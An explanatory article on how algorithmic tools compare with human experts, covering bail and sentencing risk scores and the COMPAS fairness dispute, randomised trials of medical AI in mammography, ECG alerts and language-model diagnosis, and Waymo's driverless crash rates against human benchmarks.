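Judges elsewhere ignore risk scores at least as often. Kentucky made a risk assessment mandatory before trial. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that if judges there had always followed its recommendations, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. The rate actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%.

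New York City's current tool, the Release Assessment, estimates whether a defendant will attend every court date. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 arraignments (first court hearings) from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions for 88% of defendants. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felonies and 30% of violent felonies.

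The tool recommended release at nearly the same rate for each racial group, but judges did not follow its advice equally. When it recommended release in violent felony cases, judges released 43% of white defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants. About half of the gap between Black and white defendants remained after Goh and colleagues adjusted for charge, criminal history, housing and other facts. Judges also set aside the advice more often for people with past convictions or no stable address, although the tool already accounts for both. In nonviolent felony cases, judges in the Bronx followed advice to release 72% of the time, compared with about 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

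The study favours training judges to rely on the tool more, noting that 90% of released defendants with a favourable recommendation attended every court date. But that figure covers only the people judges chose to release, so it can't show that the defendants they held would have done as well. The study also can't show whether judges who disagreed with the tool had looked at its recommendation.

Virginia introduced a risk score in 2003 to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often departed from it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges' leniency relative to the score's advice varied with a defendant's age, marital status and employment, and that judges were harsher towards Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the score, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people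 would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. They assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so their estimate is open to the error in the example of the absent relatives. The score's influence on judges also fell over time, contrary to what people worried about blind deference would expect.

Frequent overrides would be fine if judges were good at choosing them. Meehl had asked for someone to count how often an expert's exceptions turn out to be right. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang did something close to that, using the random assignment of cases to compare 62 bail judges. About nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better.

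To find out what the better judges noticed, the researchers collected details that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness, an out-of-state address and the pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these to a model of the judges' decisions made it better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting the others'. The successful judges were much less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether a defendant will cause trouble. This evidence is only suggestive because the successful group included so few judges, but it fits Meehl's broken-leg argument.

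Taken together, studies of courts before and after they adopted risk tools show small benefits at best. A 2019 review of 22 such studies found modest reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A later section covers experiments outside courts, which give some idea of when algorithmic advice helps more.

### The COMPAS fairness dispute

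In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused the COMPAS risk score of bias. Among defendants in a Florida county who did not go on to reoffend, the score rated Black people as medium or high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims can be true, and when groups reoffend at different rates, such a conflict is almost unavoidable.

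Suppose 500 of the 1,000 defendants in group A will reoffend, and 300 of the 1,000 in group B will. A tool rates each defendant as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of the people it rates high and 20% of those it rates low go on to reoffend, so the tool is equally well calibrated for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 750 | 250 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
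| Rated low risk | 250 | 750 |
| Rated low risk and reoffend | 50 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders rated high (false positive rate) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Reoffenders rated low (false negative rate) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

A given rating corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Yet people in group A who would never reoffend are four times as likely to get a high rating as their counterparts in group B, and reoffenders in group B are five times as likely to get a low rating as those in group A.

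Now suppose a designer instead gives both groups a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%. In group A the tool rates 450 people high risk, and 350 of them (78%) reoffend. In group B it rates 350 people high risk, and 210 of them (60%) reoffend. Although the error rates are equal, a judge should take a "high risk" rating more seriously for group A than for group B.

A short formula shows that no cleverer design could escape this. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of high-rated people who reoffend, and FNR and FPR the false negative and false positive rates. In a group of N people, pN will reoffend, and the tool rates a share (1 − FNR) of them high. For each of these correct ratings there are (1 − v)/v incorrect ones. Dividing the incorrect ratings by the (1 − p)N people who won't reoffend gives

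FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 60%, as in the table. If two groups have the same v and FNR but different rates of reoffending (p), their FPRs must differ unless the tool never wrongly rates anyone as high risk. Better prediction eases the conflict, because as v approaches 100% the middle term approaches zero, and so do both groups' false positive rates.

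Whether calibration or equal error rates matter more is a moral question. A judge needs a rating to mean the same thing in every case, which is calibration, but a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble also wants the same chance as anyone else of avoiding a wrong rating. Researchers who validate these tools usually check only whether ratings mean the same thing across groups. A review of 11 studies found pretrial tools about equally valid across racial groups in most cases, though three studies reported lower validity for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that checking error rates might have given a different answer.

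The rates of reoffending also come from police records. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 500 and 300 comes from policing, and a tool can be perfectly calibrated to arrests while overstating how often that group reoffends. Missed court dates are more reliable to predict because the court itself records them.

The same arithmetic applies to judges, who also wrongly jail some people and wrongly release others. Anyone who has a formula's scores and the outcomes can calculate its error rates for each group. Judges don't write down their estimates of risk, so researchers needed random assignment and years of work to find out which judges were making mistakes.

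## Does AI diagnose and treat patients better than doctors?

Doctors find out whether they were right more often than bail judges do. A biopsy shows whether a lump was cancer, and a patient who goes home untreated may come back sicker. Hospitals are also used to running randomised trials, so researchers have tested medical AI far more thoroughly than court tools.

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) collected 54 of these trials. On each trial's main measure, the AI did better in 40, equally well in nine and worse in one, while four had mixed results. Results were consistently favourable in the 17 trials of systems that read images or other signals, but varied in the 15 trials of systems that predicted risk or recommended treatment. The other 22 tested chatbots and apps that coach patients, which is a different job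 from the doctor's.

Trials of medical AI seldom use survival as their main measure. In *When medical AI is lifesaving* (2024), Topol reviewed 88 earlier trials and found that none aimed mainly to reduce deaths. Most measured more immediate results, such as the number of polyps doctors found. An AI system can outperform doctors on past cases without changing what they do, and even when it does change what they do, patients may not become healthier.

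### Reading mammograms

AI is very accurate on old mammograms. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, several systems tested on records from Norway's screening programme had AUCs of about 0.93. The selective labels problem is milder here than in bail. Doctors only do a biopsy if someone found the mammogram suspicious, but a missed cancer will usually be diagnosed later. If it is diagnosed before the next screening, it is called an interval cancer.

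*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes Transpara, a commercial system that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. Its makers set the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms get each score. In studies of old records, Transpara gave a 10 to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found and to 45% of the interval cancers, which radiologists had missed.

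Even so, most women with a score of 10 are healthy. In Sweden, screening finds about five cancers per 1,000 women, and nearly two more appear before the next appointment. Of the 100 women in every 1,000 who score 10, about five have cancer, and someone still has to identify them.

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested the system in routine Swedish screening, with 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two groups. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, the second knowing what the first had concluded. For the other half, the procedure was as follows:

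1. The software scored the mammogram.
2. One radiologist read it if the score was 1 to 9, and two did if it was 10.
3. Radiologists saw the score before they started. If it was 8 or more, they looked at the image a second time with the software's marks on suspicious spots.
4. If the mammogram was in the riskiest 1%, they had instructions to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
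5. In doubtful cases, two radiologists could meet and decide together.

Among the first 80,033 women, this took 46,345 readings, compared with 83,231 for the standard method, a saving of 44%. Results for the whole trial come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and from a review of the trial's three reports by Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*

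| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers mainly worried that interval cancers would rise once one radiologist read most of the mammograms alone. They ran a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Because the method would save so much work, they set the margin at 20% more interval cancers.

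The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 0.65 to 1.18. The AI method narrowly passed because 1.18 is below the limit of 1.2. If the true value were 1.18, there would be about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened with AI.

Passing the trial's test doesn't mean that the AI method reduced interval cancers. There were 82 with the AI method and 93 with the other. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 41% of the time. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless has the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI method also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these figures only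 as descriptions.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. The AI method found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within two years. Some would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding those earlier may help. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding such cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it raises measured sensitivity as much as a useful detection does.

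There is some reason to worry about overdiagnosis. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group had 60 "in situ" cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, compared with 38 in the other group. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The next screening rounds should help settle the matter. If the extra cancers were caught early, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group next time.

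MASAI compared a radiologist using AI with two radiologists working without it, so it didn't test AI against radiologists. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Gommers said the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", since at least one radiologist read every image. All the reading took place at one Swedish centre, on images from one manufacturer's machines, and most of the 16 radiologists had years of experience. A clinic with other equipment or less experienced staff may get different results.

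AI has done similar work during colonoscopies, marking possible polyps on the screen while the doctor moves the camera. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors using the software found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it. The gain came mainly from small growths, and the trial didn't follow patients to see whether fewer got cancer.

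### Warnings from an electrocardiogram

A 2024 trial in Taiwan went further and counted deaths. Researchers had trained a neural network to use an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate how likely a patient was to die soon. Doctors don't normally try to estimate this from the recording. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) tested the network on 15,965 patients under the care of 39 doctors. The doctors received the network's report for a randomly chosen half of the patients, with a warning if it rated the patient as high-risk.

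The warning went out when a patient scored higher than 95% of people in earlier research. Hospital patients are sicker than average, so about 10% of them triggered it. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, or about one death fewer for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' risk of dying over time, was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99. The true reduction in risk could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 1%.

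Most of the benefit went to patients the network rated as high risk (hazard ratio 0.69), as one would expect if the warnings were responsible, since doctors received no warnings about the other patients. Doctors also gave high-risk patients more intensive care when warned about them.

The alert doesn't name a disease. It can save a life only if it flags someone the doctor wasn't already worried about, and the doctor then finds the problem and treats it in time. The trial doesn't show how often each of these steps happened. Deaths from heart disease among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but with about 800 high-risk patients in each group, that means roughly 19 deaths against two. The alert group had about 56 fewer deaths in all, so heart disease accounts for only about a third of the difference. Lin, Liu and colleagues say they don't yet fully understand how the alert reduced deaths.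 The published trial report discloses that some of them stand to gain financially if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the software.

In another trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, the warning didn't change care. The network looked for low ejection fraction, a sign that the heart is pumping out too little blood with each beat. A doctor can confirm this with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Doctors who saw the network's results ordered the scan for 17.1% of patients, and those who didn't ordered it for 17.3%. Death rates were 4.3% and 4.5%, with a hazard ratio of 1.00. Because care was the same in both groups, the trial provides little evidence about whether the network was right.

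The same idea worked better in primary care. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, describe an American trial of 22,641 adults in which a similar alert raised new diagnoses of low ejection fraction from 1.6% to 2.1%. Among patients the network flagged, the rate rose from 14.5% to 19.5%. General practitioners have less reason than hospital doctors to already suspect a heart problem, so an alert is more likely to give them new information.

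Getting patients to take the follow-up test can also be a problem. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial of 23,745 people in England that used machine learning to choose whom to test for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Among high-risk people, 5.63% of those offered the test were diagnosed, compared with 4.93% of those receiving ordinary care, a difference that could be due to chance. The figure was 9.41% among those who took the test, but this is weaker evidence because people who turn up for a test may differ from people who don't.

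Taj and colleagues searched for every study in which doctors treating adults in general medicine had received advice from a working AI system, and found nine. Care consistently improved, with patients getting antibiotics faster, for instance, but there was little evidence that patients did better. Four studies reported fewer deaths, and three of those were not randomised. One covered 19 American hospitals, where a model estimated every hour how likely each patient was to deteriorate. Nurses working remotely checked the scores so that ward staff didn't have to deal with every alarm. After adjustment, deaths within 30 days were 16% lower than in hospitals still waiting for the system, though the hospitals may have differed in other ways. Taj and colleagues conclude that how an alert reaches staff, and whether anyone acts on it, matters about as much as the model's accuracy. A widely used American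 sepsis alert had trouble with both, as a later section explains.

### Language models on written cases

The boldest claims for AI in medicine now concern language models, which can read a whole case history and suggest a diagnosis. The most prominent example is Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, which diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases in a study published in *Science* in October 2026.

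Most earlier medical AI received all the facts at once. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how Microsoft's orchestrator works in stages. It has a language model play a panel of doctors who decide what to ask the patient and what to look for in the physical examination, order tests based on the answers, and revise their list of possible diagnoses after each result.

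The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes puzzling ones for teaching. Microsoft turned each into an interactive exercise in which a human or an AI starts with a short summary. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the rest of the file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Every test and visit has a price, and the researchers score both whether the final diagnosis is right and how much it cost to reach.

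Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, which announced an earlier version of the system in 2025, reported 85.5% accuracy with OpenAI's o3 model. The 21 British and American doctors who took the same test scored 20%, but they could not use search engines, language models or any other medical reference (Antera News, 2025). Few doctors work without such references, which are especially useful when a disease is rare.

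The 2026 study addressed part of this objection. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* ("Better than a doctor") (박, 2026) reports that general doctors without references got 22% of the difficult cases right, while doctors with textbooks and web search got 36%. References therefore closed 14 points of the 61-point gap between doctors and the system. On American emergency department records, which contain more ordinary illness, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. The tests the system ordered would have cost a third to a half as much as the doctors' tests.

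Hospitals would normally send the difficult cases to specialists or a team rather than a general doctor working alone, but the study included neither. Сизов (2026) makes this point in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* ("Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors at diagnosing complex cases"), and adds that much of the improvement came from better underlying models, with a further gain from the orchestrator. It is fair to conclude that the system has far more knowledge of rare diseases than a general doctor, which is useful but less surprising than the headlines suggest.

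The game also differs from a clinic in ways that favour a machine. Patients forget things, contradict themselves and don't mention embarrassing symptoms, whereas the gatekeeper answers in clear medical language. The cases are also published, so a model's training data may include some of them.

All of the journal's cases also have a notable diagnosis, while most people who visit a clinic with a headache don't. Suppose a rare disease affects one in 1,000 patients with some complaint, and a system detects it in 83% of those who have it but wrongly suggests it in 2% of those who don't. Among 100,000 patients, it would correctly detect the disease in 83 and raise 1,998 false alarms, so only 4% of its warnings would be correct. The benchmark measures how often the system detects a disease that is present, but a clinic would also need to know how often it raises false alarms.

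In April 2026, *Science* published a comparison closer to real practice, by Peter Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They tested OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, on written tasks and on the records of 76 patients from the hospital's emergency department, as M3 Global Research reports. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the team graded the diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission to the hospital.

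Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model gave the right diagnosis or one close to it in 67% of cases on arrival, when least is known, against 55% for doctors, a difference of nine patients. The comparison used real, untidy records, which makes it better evidence than a teaching case. But the model and the doctors worked from the same written notes, whereas doctors at a bedside can also see how ill a person looks, and nobody acted on the model's answers. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises treating such models as a source of second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive.

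A language model can also choose its own tests. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ferber and colleagues had one work through past emergency cases in a simulated hospital record system. On 311 cases that doctors also attempted, the model got 87.8% of the diagnoses right, compared with 78.1% for the doctors. It requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with their 38.3%. The cases covered only eight diagnoses, and the researchers had generated the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries, which people write when they already know the diagnosis.

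The comparisons leave little doubt that language models now outperform general doctors at diagnosis from written information. This does not necessarily mean that doctors diagnose better when they use the models. In an earlier randomised trial covered by Sánchez, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. A later section discusses possible reasons.

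Microsoft has begun studying its orchestrator with Beth Israel Deaconess, in the emergency department and on the wards. Until the results are published, there is no evidence about how the orchestrator affects patients. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation "did not establish patient outcomes".

### Language models in clinics

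The best evidence on patients comes from Kenya and Nigeria, where a clinic's staff may have no specialist to call. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues published a study of 39,849 visits to clinics run by Penda Health, a primary care company in Nairobi. Some clinicians worked with an AI tool and others without it. The tool read the electronic record as the clinician filled it in and gave a green, yellow or red signal, so the clinician didn't have to remember to ask for help. It used a model from OpenAI, which took part in the research.

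Doctors who had not been involved in the visits then reviewed the notes from a sample of them. They found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. There was no statistically significant difference in patients' reports of recovery.

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a stricter test, a cluster-randomised trial of language-model support for clinicians in Kenya, with 9,691 patients. The trial assigned groups of patients instead of individuals, so that clinicians couldn't use the tool for one patient and then apply its advice to another who was meant to be treated without it. Clinicians with AI support again made better-scoring decisions, but treatment failed in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't have it.

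One possible explanation is that the decisions weren't much better in the first place. Jason Abaluck and colleagues tested this at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, using a design that was unusually good at separating good notes from good care. A health worker saw each patient and drafted a plan, then could revise it after a language model commented on it. The researchers judged the plans from before and after the model's comments in three ways.

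| Who or what judged the plans | What the judge had to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors, afterwards | The written notes | Preferred the plans made with the model |
| Doctors at the clinic | Their own examination of the same patient | Saw little or no improvement |
| Laboratory tests | Blood and urine | Mixed, with no significant rise in the number of illnesses detected |

Health workers changed what they prescribed for more than half of the patients in response to the model's advice, and said they were happy with the advice. With the model's help, they ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative.

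Only the reviewers who judged from the notes saw an improvement, plausibly because the model works from the notes too. If a health worker fails to record a fever, or writes down the wrong symptom, the model will suggest a plan that suits the notes. A reviewer who has only the notes will approve of it, because that reviewer is partly measuring how well the plan fits the record. A doctor who has examined the patient may see that the plan is wrong for them.

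This makes the fall in errors at the Kenyan clinics harder to trust, because Korom's reviewers also worked from notes. It also matters for the simulations, where the written file is always accurate. But the Nigerian study covered only two clinics, and its results may not apply to staff who take fuller notes or to later models that ask for missing information.

### Why better decisions may not show up as better health

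Even if the Kenyan clinicians' decisions were better, the trial would probably not have detected an improvement in patients' health. Most people who visit a primary care clinic have something mild that will clear up whatever the clinician does. Others have illnesses that no prescription available there would fix, so better decisions can only help the remaining patients.

Suppose that treatment fails in 20 of every 1,000 patients, and that clinicians' mistakes cause five of those failures. A tool that prevents 13% of such mistakes would prevent 0.65 failures per 1,000 patients, lowering the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.935%. That is a real benefit for a country with millions of visits a year, but an ordinary trial would be too small to detect it.

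A rule of thumb gives the number of patients needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the average failure rate in the two groups, and d is the difference between them. Because d is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many patients.

| Failure rate falls from | to | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
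| 2.0% | 1.5% | About 11,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.8% | About 75,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.935% | About 730,000 |
| 20% | 15% | About 900 |

The Kenyan trial, with 9,691 patients, was too small to reliably detect even the first of these changes. Treatment failures were 0.2 percentage points more common with the tool. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error is nearly 0.6 points either way, so the tool might have prevented almost a fifth of treatment failures or increased them by more than a third.

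Assigning patients in groups increases the uncertainty, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Researchers can adjust for this by dividing the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number in each group and ρ measures how similar results are within a group. With 100 patients per group and a ρ of only 0.01, the trial would provide about as much information as one half its size that assigned patients individually.

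The tool is therefore unlikely to have had the large benefit that some advocates have predicted for places with few doctors. The result doesn't support the claim that the tool made patients healthier, but it doesn't show that it was useless either.

Advice also has to be followed, and the treatment has to work. A model may correctly suggest an antibiotic that the pharmacy has run out of, or a referral to a hospital that the patient can't afford to reach. In the trial of low ejection fraction, the problem arose before treatment, when doctors who saw the network's results didn't order more heart scans.

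Trials of AI are more likely to show a benefit where bad outcomes are common and treatable. The first and last rows of the table both show failures falling by a quarter, but the trial in the last row needs less than a tenth as many patients because failure is ten times as common. This may partly explain why the Taiwanese electrocardiogram trial could detect a change in deaths. It enrolled hospital patients, of whom about 4% died within 90 days, and most of the benefit came from the sickest tenth. But a trial restricted to very sick people would provide little evidence about how the same tool affects the healthy majority, who can only be harmed by an unnecessary test or drug.

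## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Researchers compare how often driverless cars crash with how often people crash on similar roads, because nobody has run a randomised trial. On this measure driverless cars injure far fewer people than the average driver does. But nearly all the evidence comes from one company, Waymo, and its cars haven't yet driven far enough to show whether they also cause fewer deaths.

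### Which cars test the question

Engineers grade automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, which many new cars offer, the car can steer and brake, but a person has to watch the road the whole time. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, with a person in the driver's seat ready to take over. A Level 4 car drives itself without human supervision, but only under set conditions, such as within one city. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere, in any conditions, but none exists yet.

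Only Level 4 cars with nobody at the wheel show how well a machine drives without help. A Level 2 car may avoid a crash because its driver stepped in, or crash because its driver stopped paying attention, as people who supervise machines tend to do.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has run Level 4 taxis for the public in Phoenix since 2020. It later added San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and now operates in 15 American cities.

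### How to compare crash rates

A crash rate can count either crashes or crashed vehicles per mile. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same record as these two drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles. Waymo, which publishes its crash figures online, therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for both its own cars and human-driven cars.

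The comparison has to cover similar roads too. Suppose people cause six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a tenth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.4. A taxi company that does 70% of its driving downtown should expect 4.8 if its cars are only as good as people. If its rate is 1.2, that is 75% lower than people's would be on the same streets, but only 50% lower than the city average. Waymo adjusts local police records in this way for the areas where its cars drive most.

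The hardest part of comparing driverless cars with human drivers is deciding what counts as a crash. American rules made companies report nearly any contact their driverless cars had, and until 2025 that included a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Human drivers report far less to the police. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this by dividing the police-reported figure for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by almost half.

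That correction has a modest effect on the result. With it, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Without it, the human rate is about 2.56 and Waymo's is 74% lower.

### What the two main comparisons found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how its researchers worked through the reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024:

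1. They removed hundreds of duplicate reports.
2. They dropped incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. This left 736 crashes.
3. They kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A crash that set off an airbag counted. One in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene did not. This left about 159 crashes, of which 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies.
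4. They calculated rates for Waymo alone, because no other company had published its mileage. Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened with nobody supervising.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. This was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places, who would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance. The third step depends on the researchers' judgement, but they would have to have wrongly excluded about 136 Waymo crashes for the gap to disappear. The filter may even have biased the comparison against Waymo, because it kept the crashes that a person ought to report, whereas police records contain only the ones that people did report.

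Waymo's own figures run through June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles. The table sets the two comparisons side by side.

| | IIHS: all crashes worth reporting to the police, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes that injured anyone, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All cities | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
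| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | not covered | 87% fewer |

The overall figures differ mostly because they count different types of crashes. When the IIHS researchers looked only at injury crashes, they found 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The advantage is smaller for minor collisions. The IIHS study's figure for Austin comes from a small sample, because Waymo began limited service there only in 2024. Its cars have since driven 21 million miles in the city.

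The gap in San Francisco is harder to explain. Minor crashes must account for some of it, and Waymo's adjustment for busy streets may account for more. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while its own cars have rates of 0.67 and 0.56. Because the cars' rates are similar in the two cities, the size of the reduction in each depends mostly on the human rate.

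Waymo reports that its cars had three crashes involving a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Although three is a small number, chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Even if the cars had been lucky and their long-run average were nearer nine, the reduction would still be about 85%.

Waymo's cars avoid the most injury crashes at junctions, where they had 15 crashes with another vehicle and human drivers would have had 404. The percentage reduction is slightly larger for single-vehicle crashes, of which Waymo's cars had two and human drivers would have had 72. The cars do worst in rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169 for human drivers. Waymo's figures include every crash regardless of fault, and a car can do little about a driver who runs into the back of it. An earlier peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of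 Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found a 96% reduction at junctions over 56.7 million miles. The reduction is still 96% after nearly five times that distance.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Deaths on the road are rare per mile, even with people driving. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which means 1.02 deaths for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. At that rate, Waymo's distance would produce

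271.3 million × 1.02 / 100 million ≈ 2.8 deaths

*Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report by the transport research group TRIP, puts the rate for all of 2025 at 1.10. That rate would give 3.0.

When 2.8 deaths are expected, chance would produce none about 6% of the time, one or none about a quarter of the time, and two or fewer almost half the time. Even a record with no deaths would therefore narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to test deaths separately, and it counts them together with serious injuries. Any fatal crashes in its figures are therefore among the three serious ones.

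This calculation is rough because the national rate includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, and motorcyclists die 36 times as often per mile as people in cars. The rate also counts each death once, even if two vehicles crashed, so a fair figure per vehicle would be somewhat higher. But no reasonable adjustment would raise the three expected deaths enough to support a conclusion. If Waymo's cars prevent 82% of deaths, it would take about 780 million miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and about 2.6 billion if they prevent half.

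Companies can also test their software in simulated fatal crashes. Waymo reconstructed some that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo built the simulation, and reconstructions of human crashes don't test for fatal mistakes that only the software might make.

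### What the comparison leaves out

The average human driver is the right standard for judging what would happen if Waymo's cars replaced ordinary traffic. But that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so it is too low a standard for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver. Nobody has published the mileage data needed to compare those two.

A related objection is that Waymo's cars are new and new cars are safer, but newness explains very little of the difference in insurance claims. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers of all cars, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Claims also avoid some of the problems with police reports, though Waymo took part in this study too.

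Driverless taxis have no driver to injure and sometimes carry no passengers, which lowers the number of injuries even if they drive no better than humans. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

Time of day is a bigger gap in the comparison. People crash more often late at night, but the public mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't match its trips to human trips by hour.

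Driverless cars also have some human help. When a car meets something unusual, it can contact a person at a remote centre for more information. The crash rate therefore reflects the software with that help, and doesn't show how the software would do without it. This is relevant to the debate about whether machines can manage without human judgement, though it makes little difference to a passenger.

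The results also apply only to certain roads. Waymo maps a city in detail before carrying passengers there, and none of the cities in its comparison gets much snow. Its benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo began offering public rides only in November 2025.

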